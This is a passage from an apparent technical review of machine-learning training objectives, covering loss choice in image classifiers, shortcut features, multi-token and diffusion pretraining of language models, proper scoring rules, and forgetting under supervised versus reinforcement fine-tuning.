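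Zhou and colleagues also trained networks of four widths on small photographs in ten classes. With the widest network and 800 passes through the data, cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and squared error all approached collapse and had nearly the same test accuracy. With narrower networks or shorter training, some differences among the losses were too large to ignore.

The ImageNet networks had not reached this ideal, since their class separation on the training images ranged from 0.349 to 0.845 across objectives, and it would have been 1 under every objective if they had. Kornblith and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out images was highest, whereas collapse occurs after training errors have vanished, so the two results describe different stages of training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that one loss outperforms another when training has not reached the shared solution.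 The choice of loss can therefore still matter, despite the theorem, for the many networks whose training stops earlier.

Reaching the shared solution would not help with transfer either, because fully collapsed features identify an image's class and nothing else about it. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that features of test images do not collapse, so in practice some other information survives. They leave transfer to future work, but note that it has improved with some losses designed to prevent collapse.

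### Shortcut features

Cross-entropy can also lead a network to rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. In the experiment with stars and moons by Geirhos and colleagues, the shortcut was the position of the shape.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose position and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, with position coded as +3 for stars and −3 for moons, and shape as +1 and −1. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent changes the weight on position three times as fast as the weight on shape. When the weights reach 1.5 and 0.5, every training star has a score of 5 and a probability of 99.3% of being a star. The slope of the loss with respect to the score has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.007, so training has almost stopped. If a star then appears where the moons used to be, its score is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model gives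 it a 98% probability of being a moon.

Squared error would not prevent this. With targets of +1 and −1, gradient descent stops at weights of 0.3 and 0.1, which have the same ratio and misclassify the same star. Both losses measure only how well the model predicts the label, so once it can do that from one feature, a second feature that always agrees with the first reduces the loss little or not at all. Cross-entropy does not appear to be unusually bad in this respect, since features trained with it on ImageNet kept more information beyond the label than those trained with the other losses. Making the model rely on shape requires either training images in which position and shape indicate different labels or an extra term in the objective.

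### Classification, contrastive and reconstruction objectives

Objectives that do not use labels reward a network for keeping different information. *Contrastive* methods such as SimCLR make two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to pick out the matching copy from a batch of other images. The objective is log loss with individual photographs in place of classes. It rewards the network for recording whether a cat is indoors, which helps distinguish two photographs of cats, but gives little reward for recording colours that the alterations change. A *reconstruction* objective trains the network to restore a damaged image, so it also rewards recording colour and texture.

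In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether features differ in this way. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects and split each model's table of similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions. A dimension might group photographs of animals, food, or things with a similar texture. Its *universality* score measures how closely it matches a dimension in each of the other models, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match.

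Their most controlled comparison of objectives used networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on tasks about three-dimensional structure. Object classification had the highest score of any single task, and denoising, a simple form of reconstruction, had the lowest. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores between the 23 networks. All 23 scored well below the typical model in the full collection. Features with low scores may still be useful. Denoising is much simpler than filling in large hidden parts of an image, so its low score may not apply to newer reconstruction methods.

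Among the other label-free objectives, contrastive and related methods scored higher than tasks such as solving jigsaws made from an image, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Because there were only ten networks and the estimated effect was large, this is weak evidence that the choice among these objectives does not matter.

The architecture also affects how much the objective matters. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) measured how well networks' features predicted primates' object-recognition errors and the activity of neurons in their visual areas. They trained ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer with labels, with SimCLR, and with DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. All the combinations levelled off at about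 the same score. The transformer took many more steps to reach it with labels than with either label-free objective, while ResNet-50 progressed at a similar rate under all three. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so it has built-in assumptions about images, which probably leave less for the objective to determine.

### Does the objective decide how similar models are?

Some researchers suspect that capable models converge on the same representation whatever their objective. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tests whether this apparent similarity depends on the images used to measure it. The study calculated the CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then checked whether the pattern of similarities was the same across datasets.

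For example, three pairs of models might have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 on photographs of flowers, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on satellite images. Each similarity is 0.2 lower on the satellite images, but the differences between the pairs are the same, so the correlation between the two lists is 1. Across all models and pairs of collections, the average correlation was 0.76. It was highest among models trained without labels or captions, and lowest between models trained to classify images and models trained to match images with text. Architecture made little difference, and model size made less difference than the objective.

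The study used existing models, so models with different objectives also differed in their training data. For instance, only models trained on images and text had used the largest datasets, and none of those had been trained on ImageNet. The features also came from different kinds of layer, and Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that those of the label-free models may have been taken further from the model's training task. This is a serious alternative explanation, because Kornblith and colleagues found the effects of the objective concentrated near the output. The study shows a strong association with the objective, but not how much the objective alone contributed.

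Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice, including the objective, accounts for universal dimensions. This seems to conflict with Ciernik and colleagues' findings, but the two studies mostly measure different things. Ciernik and colleagues asked whether the pattern of similarities between models stays the same when the images change, while Mahner and colleagues asked whether particular dimensions recur across models on the same images. Networks A and B show how both findings can hold. They share a dimension that separates cats from dogs, which would count as universal if most other models had it too. Yet their CKA is 0.71 on the four photographs and 1 on the two indoor ones, where network B's second feature does not vary.

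Mahner and colleagues also found that universal dimensions contribute no more to a model's table of similarities than dimensions specific to that model. Two models can therefore share their universal dimensions and still have a fairly low CKA. The researchers' comparison of visual tasks shows that the objective can matter a great deal when the architecture and images stay the same. Universality also rose in eight of nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements of similarity. The evidence suggests that many objectives produce a common core of features, and that the objective affects how much of this core a model learns and what else the model represents.

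### Value functions trained by classification

In reinforcement learning, a *value function* estimates the total future reward that follows from an action, with later rewards counting for less. A network usually learns this function by minimising squared error against a target that depends on its own estimates, so the target changes when they do. For example, if an action earns 1 point and the best next action has an estimated value of 10, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

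In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) kept the rest of the network but trained it by classification, with a cross-entropy loss, instead of regression. They divided the range of possible values into bins. The network gave each bin a probability, and its estimate was the mean of this distribution. The simplest version, two-hot, splits the target between the two nearest bins, so a target of 10.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 at 10 and 0.3 at 11. Their preferred version, HL-Gauss, spreads the target over about six neighbouring bins in the shape of a normal distribution. An ideal model would give essentially the same estimates as under squared error, so any large difference must come from how real networks learn.

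HL-Gauss did substantially better than squared error on several tasks:

| Task | Improvement over squared error |
|---|---|
| Single Atari games, network with several expert modules | about 30% |
| Many Atari games or game variants with one network | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
| Wordle, a word-guessing game | 40% |
| Simulated robot picking up kitchen objects | 67% |

On 63 variants of the game *Asteroids*, networks trained with squared error scored markedly lower as they grew, while those trained with HL-Gauss scored slightly higher. HL-Gauss also improved a chess model, but the baseline there was a different classification target, not squared error.

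Two further tests narrow down the cause. Using the same bins but training their mean with squared error brought no gain, so the new form of output was not enough. This test separates the form of output from the loss, which changed together when Teney and colleagues trained image classifiers to output a class number. Two-hot, which also uses cross-entropy, did worse than squared error on Atari, so spreading the target over several bins matters too.

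Cross-entropy training also seemed to improve the networks' internal features. When the researchers froze networks trained on Atari and trained only a new linear layer to play again, the features from cross-entropy training supported better play. The networks had generated their own training data by playing, so better play during training may have contributed to this result. Imani and White had earlier found no such improvement when they used HL-Gauss for ordinary regression, which suggests that the benefit depends on the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

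Farebrother and colleagues tested two of those difficulties, noisy targets and moving targets. When they added random noise to the rewards, HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error. They also removed the randomness from the Atari games and report that the two losses then performed about equally, although they state the opposite in the chart's caption. The evidence on moving targets is clearer. Most of the advantage of HL-Gauss disappeared when they trained networks to estimate the value of the fixed strategy that had produced the data, so that the targets no longer followed the network's changing choice of best action.

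### How quickly a network learns rare classes

When training stops before a network has fitted its data, its features also depend on how quickly each class is learned. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, derived this speed for a linear classifier with K classes whose inputs are at right angles to one another. Let π be a class's share of the examples and p the probability that the model gives to the correct label for that class. Without noise, and with very small training steps from zero weights, p grows at these rates:

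- cross-entropy: K/(K − 1) · π · p · (1 − p)²
- squared error on the probabilities: (K/(K − 1))² · π · p² · (1 − p)³

At the start, p is 1/K, so when there are many classes, the extra factor of p makes learning extremely slow under squared error. This factor comes from the softmax function, whose slope is close to zero when a probability is close to zero. The logarithm in cross-entropy cancels the factor. The time to learn a class is roughly proportional to (log K)/π under cross-entropy and K/π under squared error.

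With 1,000 classes, the formulas imply that p takes about 130 times as long to reach one half under squared error as under cross-entropy. The model learns common classes before rare ones under both losses, but it learns far fewer classes in the same training time under squared error. By the time a model trained with squared error has learned a class that makes up 1% of the examples, one trained with cross-entropy has learned classes that each make up less than 0.01%.

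This analysis does not explain why squared error produced such poor frozen features on ImageNet, because Kornblith and colleagues applied squared error to the raw scores, without a softmax function, and the slowdown does not arise in the same way there. Tsiolis and colleagues tested their prediction for cross-entropy by training a linear classifier on frozen features of ImageNet photographs, after making some classes much rarer than others. The classifier learned common classes first, as predicted, but the time it needed to learn a class rose somewhat faster than 1/π as classes became rarer.

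## Objectives for pretraining language models

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict tokens in a large collection of text ("Imitation and reward objectives in fine-tuning" covers later stages). The four objectives below all use log loss, and the true distribution of text is optimal under each. They differ in which tokens the network predicts and what information it can use to predict them.

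### Four objectives on one sentence

Let x₁, …, x_T be the tokens of a text. *Next-token prediction*, also called causal or autoregressive training, predicts each token from the ones before it:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

*Multi-token prediction* gives the network k outputs instead of one. Output m predicts the token m places ahead, with probability pₘ:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ (1/k) · Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

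With k = 1 this is next-token prediction again. *Masked prediction* hides a random set M of positions, usually a fixed share of the text, and the network fills them in from the visible tokens on both sides:

L = −Σ_{i in M} log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

*Masked diffusion* also hides tokens, but draws a new share r between 0 and 1 for every text. E stands for the average over these random draws:

L = −E[ (1/r) · Σ_{i in M} log p(xᵢ | visible tokens) ]

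For the sentence "the last train was late", with □ for a hidden token, typical training cases look like this:

| Objective | The network sees | It predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | the last train | was |
| Multi-token, k = 2 | the last train | was; late |
| Masked, 40% hidden | the □ train was □ | last; late |
| Masked diffusion, r near 0.8 | □ □ train □ □ | the; last; was; late |
| Masked diffusion, r near 0.2 | the last train was □ | late |

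The factor 1/r keeps cases with many hidden tokens from dominating the diffusion loss, so every possible number of hidden tokens, from one to five, contributes the average loss of a single token. The total is therefore the expected log loss of a model that fills in the sentence one token at a time in random order. In practice, a diffusion model starts with every position hidden and usually fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that the training loss therefore scores the model under orders it never uses, and that this loss is only an upper bound on the model's log loss.

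### Where next-token training fails to plan

A star graph has several paths leading out of one central node. Given the links, the end and the start, a model has to write out the path from start to end. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with the links 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The path from 3 to 0 is 3, 6, 0. The only choice is whether to go from 3 to 6 or to 7, and choosing correctly requires looking ahead to see which path ends at 0.

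In next-token training, the network sees the correct answer so far whenever it predicts the next node, which is called *teacher forcing*. To predict 0 after "3, 6", it only has to look up the link that starts at 6. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who described this failure in 2024, named the shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people.

On a path of five nodes, the shortcut lets the network predict three of the four nodes after the start. If it guesses between two branches for the other node, the loss on that prediction is log 2, or 0.69, and the average loss over the four is only 0.17. Planning would bring the loss to zero, so it is the better solution under the objective, but training fails to find it. When the trained network has to make the first choice itself, it takes the wrong branch half the time. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with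 two five-node paths, accuracy stayed at 50% however much training data they used.

With k = 2, a network of the same size (16 million parameters) reached 100% after training on 500,000 examples. At the start node, its second output has to predict a node two steps ahead, before the training text has revealed the branch. All the networks generated their answers one node at a time using only the first output, so the improvement came from training alone.

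Blocking the shortcut explains only part of multi-token prediction's advantage. Huang and colleagues also built a binary-tree task in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so the revealed nodes never determine the next one. Next-token training improved on this task with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network.

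They found gains on two puzzles as well. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs:

| Task | Next-token | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 69.5% | 82.8% | 87.5% |

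The effect is small on Countdown and very large on 3-SAT, although accuracy on 3-SAT did not rise at every step (k = 4 gave 63.1%).

### Tracing the path backward

Huang and colleagues explain the success on star graphs by looking at *attention*, the operation through which each position in a transformer collects information from other positions. The prompt in the example lists the links as pairs of nodes and ends with "0, 3", the end followed by the start. A small transformer trained with k = 2 finds the middle node in two steps:

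1. In the first layer, the final position looks at the token just before it and picks up the end node, 0. In the list of links, the position that holds 0 also looks one token back and picks up 6, because the link reads "6, 0".
2. In the second layer, the final position looks for the place in the list where 0 occurs, and copies what the first layer stored there, which is 6.

The network thus goes one link backward from the end, which is easier than searching forward because two links leave 3 but only one leads to 0.

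The second output makes the first step easy to learn. At the final position, it has to predict 0, which is always the previous token. In the simplified model that Huang and colleagues analyse, this output reads the first layer directly, so the first layer gets a clear signal to look one token back. Once the first layer does this, the second layer only has to learn to match the end node with its place in the list.

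Under next-token training, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second, which at first attends equally to all positions. This signal increases attention to positions where the answer, 6, might be. The answer is never the token just before the final position, so gradient descent pushes the first layer away from the attention pattern it needs. The difficulty is in optimisation, since the same network has parameter settings that solve the task almost perfectly.

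The proofs cover a transformer with two attention layers and no other processing, two paths of three nodes, and k = 2. They also assume fixed output weights, attention weights that start at zero, and a second layer trained only after the first is frozen. In ordinary multi-token models, all outputs sit on top of the full network, so the two signals are less neatly separated. Huang and colleagues saw qualitatively the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on five paths of five nodes, which makes it less likely that the mechanism is an artefact of the simplification. No proof covers that network, other kinds of graph, or the variant in DeepSeek-V3, which predicts the extra tokens in sequence. Experiments on puzzles can't establish whether models trained on ordinary text plan backward in this way.

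### Masked or causal training for encoders

An *encoder* turns a text into features for tasks such as classification and search. Developers have traditionally trained them by masked prediction, which lets the network use context on both sides of a token. But some of the best recent encoders began as next-token models. These were also larger than encoders trained by masked prediction and were trained on more text, so their success did not show which objective was better.

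Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, held the other factors constant. They trained models with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of English web text. They then fine-tuned every model on the same tasks, with attention in both directions, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For the 610-million-parameter models, with 40% of tokens hidden in masked training, the scores out of 100 were:

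| Task | Causal only | Masked only | Causal for a quarter of training, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 83.6 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Recognising names | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Answering questions | 42.1 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Search | 76.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

Masked training did much better on question answering, but nearly two thirds of that gap comes from one of the three datasets, ReCoRD, on which the causal model scored 0.4. On SQuAD, a more conventional test, the causal model scored 69.4 and the masked model 77.8. The advantage of masked training grew from about 2 points in the smallest models to over 5 in the largest on classification, but shrank from 3 points to about 1 on search. Causal training also restricts attention to earlier tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the attention pattern.

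Causal models learned faster at first. After 2,000 of the 42,000 training steps, the causal model scored 47.8 on search and the masked one 30.6, but the masked model had caught up by step 20,000. One likely reason for the early lead is that the causal model is trained to predict every token, while the masked model at this setting is trained to predict only 40% of them.

This makes it natural to start with causal training and then switch to masked training. With the same number of steps, this schedule did better than masked training alone on all four tasks (last column of the table). Part of the gain may come from the 40% masking rate, though. Masked-only models with other rates did better on every task, and compared with the best of them, the combined schedule gained about 0.3 points on three tasks and 2.8 on question answering. The paper's error ranges cover repeated fine-tuning but not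 repeated pretraining, so gains of 0.3 points could be due to chance.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave both of their finished 610-million-parameter models another 22,000 steps of masked training. The model that started with causal training then scored higher than the one trained only with masking on classification (88.4 against 87.5) and recognizing names (92.7 against 92.1), about the same on search, and a point lower on question answering. Someone who needs an encoder can therefore start from one of the many available next-token models without much loss.

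### Do diffusion models learn more from limited text?

When developers run out of new text, they can train on the same text again. Next-token models trained this way soon overfit, and their loss on unseen text rises. Two papers from 2025 report that masked diffusion models are much less prone to this.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes. After one pass over 100 million tokens, at the model size recommended for one-pass training, the next-token model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model (7.07 against 10.65). With more passes, the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500, while the best next-token model reached 3.71 after 50. Their fitted curves suggest that 100 passes over a text help a diffusion model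 about as much as 91 times as much fresh text would, compared with about 31 times for a next-token model. However, doubling the amount of text multiplies the computation diffusion needs to catch up by about 4.5, so next-token training remains the better choice when text is plentiful.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 480 passes over 1 billion tokens, scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, while the next-token model scored 41%. The crossover also appeared on programming tests with models of 1.7 billion parameters, trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of code, mostly Python. They estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training computation to reach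 their full potential.

Both papers attribute at least part of the advantage to the variety of prediction problems that random masking creates from one text. They disagree with a third about whether next-token models can get the same benefit. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a next-token model on inputs with tokens hidden as in diffusion, and compared it with four alternatives:

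| Training | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| Next-token | 46.8% |
| Next-token, inputs masked as in diffusion | 48.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1% |
| Next-token, weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Masking the inputs closed almost the whole gap. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit comes mainly from random token dropout rather than the diffusion loss. Stronger weight decay or ordinary dropout then made next-token training perform better than diffusion. They did not give the diffusion model the same extra regularisation, so the last two rows do not show which objective is better when both have it.

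The other two papers had tried masking too, with different results:

| Study | Next-token model and data | How it masked inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 140 million parameters, 50 passes | blocked attention to some tokens | no improvement |
| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, 96 passes over 1 billion tokens | hid a fixed share, from 10% to 90% | improvement, but well short of diffusion |
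| Gao and colleagues | 0.6 billion parameters, 120 passes over 3 billion tokens | drew a new share for every text | nearly equal to diffusion |

The designs differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Drawing a new masking share for each text gives a next-token model many lightly masked examples as well as heavily masked ones, whereas masking a fixed 90% leaves it little to learn from. Gao and colleagues also trained on five unique tokens per parameter, compared with one in Ni and colleagues' masking test, so their models were less prone to memorise the data.

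Prabhudesai and colleagues' own explanation is that diffusion trains a model to predict tokens in many different orders. When they trained next-token models on the usual order plus 15 random reorderings, the loss came close to that of diffusion. This supports their explanation but does not rule out the rival one, because reordering also makes a text harder to memorise.

To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to regularise both kinds of model well before comparing them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, came closest. They used 100 million unique tokens and measured the loss of models with 257 million parameters on new text:

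| Weight decay | Next-token | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Much stronger | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With a weight decay of 0.1, the value used in earlier comparisons, the diffusion model's loss was 0.28 lower. Stronger weight decay helped both models and removed this gap. The losses were also comparable at 140 and 664 million parameters. Most of diffusion's reported advantage therefore seems to come from next-token baselines with too little regularisation.

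The comparison still has flaws. Xu and colleagues tuned weight decay for the next-token model and reused the value for diffusion, which favours the next-token model. They also reported the final loss for next-token models but the lowest loss over all passes for diffusion, which favours diffusion. The diffusion figure is also only an upper bound on the log loss. Wang and colleagues calculated the exact log loss of diffusion models under the order in which they fill in tokens. Their fitted curves place this loss about 0.05 below the bound at the largest computing budget used in the fit. Their models and data were different, but a correction of that size would erase most of the remaining gap of 0.06 in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

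Random masking does seem to help in its own right. When Xu and colleagues added a second next-token loss on randomly masked copies of each text, well-regularised next-token models improved at every size and with every random seed. The gain rose from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The method requires two passes through the network for each batch, so it suits developers who are short of text but have spare computing power.

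Other ways of varying the prediction problem may help more, but the evidence is weaker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. The lowest loss on new text was:

| Change to next-token training | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.015 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 |
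| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 |
| Read half of the texts from right to left | 3.910 |
| Predict 1 or 2 tokens ahead, equally often | 3.890 |
| Predict 1 to 5 tokens ahead, all equally often | 4.016 |
| Predict 1 to 5 tokens ahead, mostly 1 | 3.870 |
| Best combination | 3.805 |

Both noise and changes of order helped, so each side in the dispute has identified something useful. Predicting further ahead helped when the model predicted no more than two tokens ahead or mostly predicted the next one, but not when it trained on all distances up to five equally often. However, much of the benefit in this table might disappear with better regularisation. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments stronger weight decay alone reduced the loss by 0.46.

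The claim that the diffusion objective itself helps models learn more from repeated text is thus poorly supported below about 700 million parameters. It remains open at the scale of Ni and colleagues' experiments, where none of these researchers has rerun the comparison with strong weight decay. To settle it, researchers would need to run that comparison at several billion parameters, tune each objective separately, score diffusion by its exact log loss, and also compare results on practical tasks. Practical tasks matter because Ni and colleagues found that next-token models can keep improving on them after loss on new text has begun to rise ("Training objective, evaluation metric and intended purpose" discusses such mismatches).

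For text that is not repeated, next-token training still takes less computation than diffusion, which is usually estimated to need about 16 times as much to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues obtained 17.8 using the upper bound on log loss and 12.8 for the same models using the exact log loss. The figure fell to 3.0 with a more efficient architecture that generates blocks of four tokens from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. Such a hybrid lacks much of the flexibility in token order that distinguishes diffusion from next-token prediction.

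### Replacing log loss with another proper score

Any strictly proper scoring rule could replace log loss in these formulas, and the perfect model would be the same. Log loss is more convenient than the others because its values for individual tokens add up to its value for the whole text, and each depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. The Brier score for a token adds up squared errors over the entire vocabulary. This is feasible for one token at a time, but scoring a whole text this way would require a sum over all possible texts, of which there are far too many.

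Log loss rewards small increases in the probability of rare tokens much more than the Brier score does. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log loss falls by 6.9, while its Brier score, which can be as high as 2, falls by less than 0.005. A language model that cannot fit everything would therefore gain little under the Brier score from learning rare names and facts, unless it learned them well enough to make them likely.

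Learning would also start slowly, as Tsiolis and colleagues found for squared error on probabilities. If an untrained network gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability, the slope of the squared error with respect to the correct token's raw score is 25,000 times smaller than that of log loss. An optimiser such as Adam can compensate for slopes that are small everywhere, but tokens the model already predicts well would still influence each step much more than tokens it predicts badly.

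Both problems are smaller once a model has learned a good deal with log loss. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained text generators with the Brier score and the spherical score, which are both strictly proper. They report that changing only the loss could substantially improve the generated text, including for LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The choice of proper score can therefore change a language model's behaviour. But the LLaMA models had already been pretrained with log loss, so these results do not show that another score could replace it from the start of pretraining.

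## Imitation and reward objectives in fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. Developers then usually train it further on particular tasks, a step called *fine-tuning*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates example answers written by people or other models. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and a program or a second model gives each one a numerical score, the *reward*. Models trained in these two ways can do equally well on a new task but differ in how much they have forgotten and how varied their answers are.

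### The two objectives and the penalised optimum

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to some prompt, and let q be the distribution of the example answers. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the log loss on the examples, which is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(q ‖ π).

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

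J(π) = E_π[r(Y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over the model's own answers, and β is the penalty coefficient. To find the best π, write both terms as one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

The values of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) add up to some number Z. Dividing them by Z gives a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the sum gives J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimum. If the network cannot represent π* exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the lowest reverse KL to π*.

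Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for the first two answers and 1 for the third. The products are 4.43, 2.22 and 0.1, which add up to 6.75, so the best probabilities are about 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. The table compares this optimum with some alternatives:

| Probabilities of the three answers | Expected reward | J with β = 0.5 |
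|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (starting model) | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 0.66, 0.33, 0.01 (optimum) | 0.99 | 0.955 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1 | 0.947 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.918 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.745 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.398 |

Without the penalty, the last four rows tie because any split between the first two answers earns an expected reward of 1, so the objective does not favor keeping both. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that even a tiny penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the *filtered model*, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the example, the filtered model is the 0.67 to 0.33 split.

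The effect of a given β depends on the starting model. By Dymetman's formula, the optimum is correct 90% of the time at β ≈ 0.23 if the starting model is correct 10% of the time, and at β ≈ 0.46 if the starting model is correct 50% of the time.

In practice, training samples answers from the current model and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division changes the objective. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, GRPO increases 2 · arcsin √p instead of p. Its slope is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so a small gain in p counts about five times as much on a very hard prompt as on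 a medium one. The optimum keeps the form of π*, but with β divided by this slope.

Fine-tuning by imitation and fine-tuning by reward are more similar than their formulas suggest. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that with rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty, each step of basic reinforcement learning has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers the model has just produced. In this case, the two methods differ in where their training answers come from.

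### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting imitation and reinforcement learning cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities.

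Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks and hardly changed it on unrelated tests. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so for a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Forgetting, measured on the clothing images, closely followed KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task, whichever fine-tuning method they used. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58% in the small network.

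They then calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point and used these for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused roughly as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. These two tests are the paper's best evidence that the choice of target answers matters more than the choice of algorithm.

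In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the change in accuracy on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, both in percentage points. The example answers came from a larger Llama model. REINFORCE is an older, simpler reinforcement learning algorithm.

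| New task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions, so the penalty is not the main reason GRPO causes little forgetting. Both groups of researchers attribute the low forgetting to *on-policy* data, meaning answers the current model generated itself. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from wrong answers matters. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while training on correct and incorrect answers from elsewhere caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

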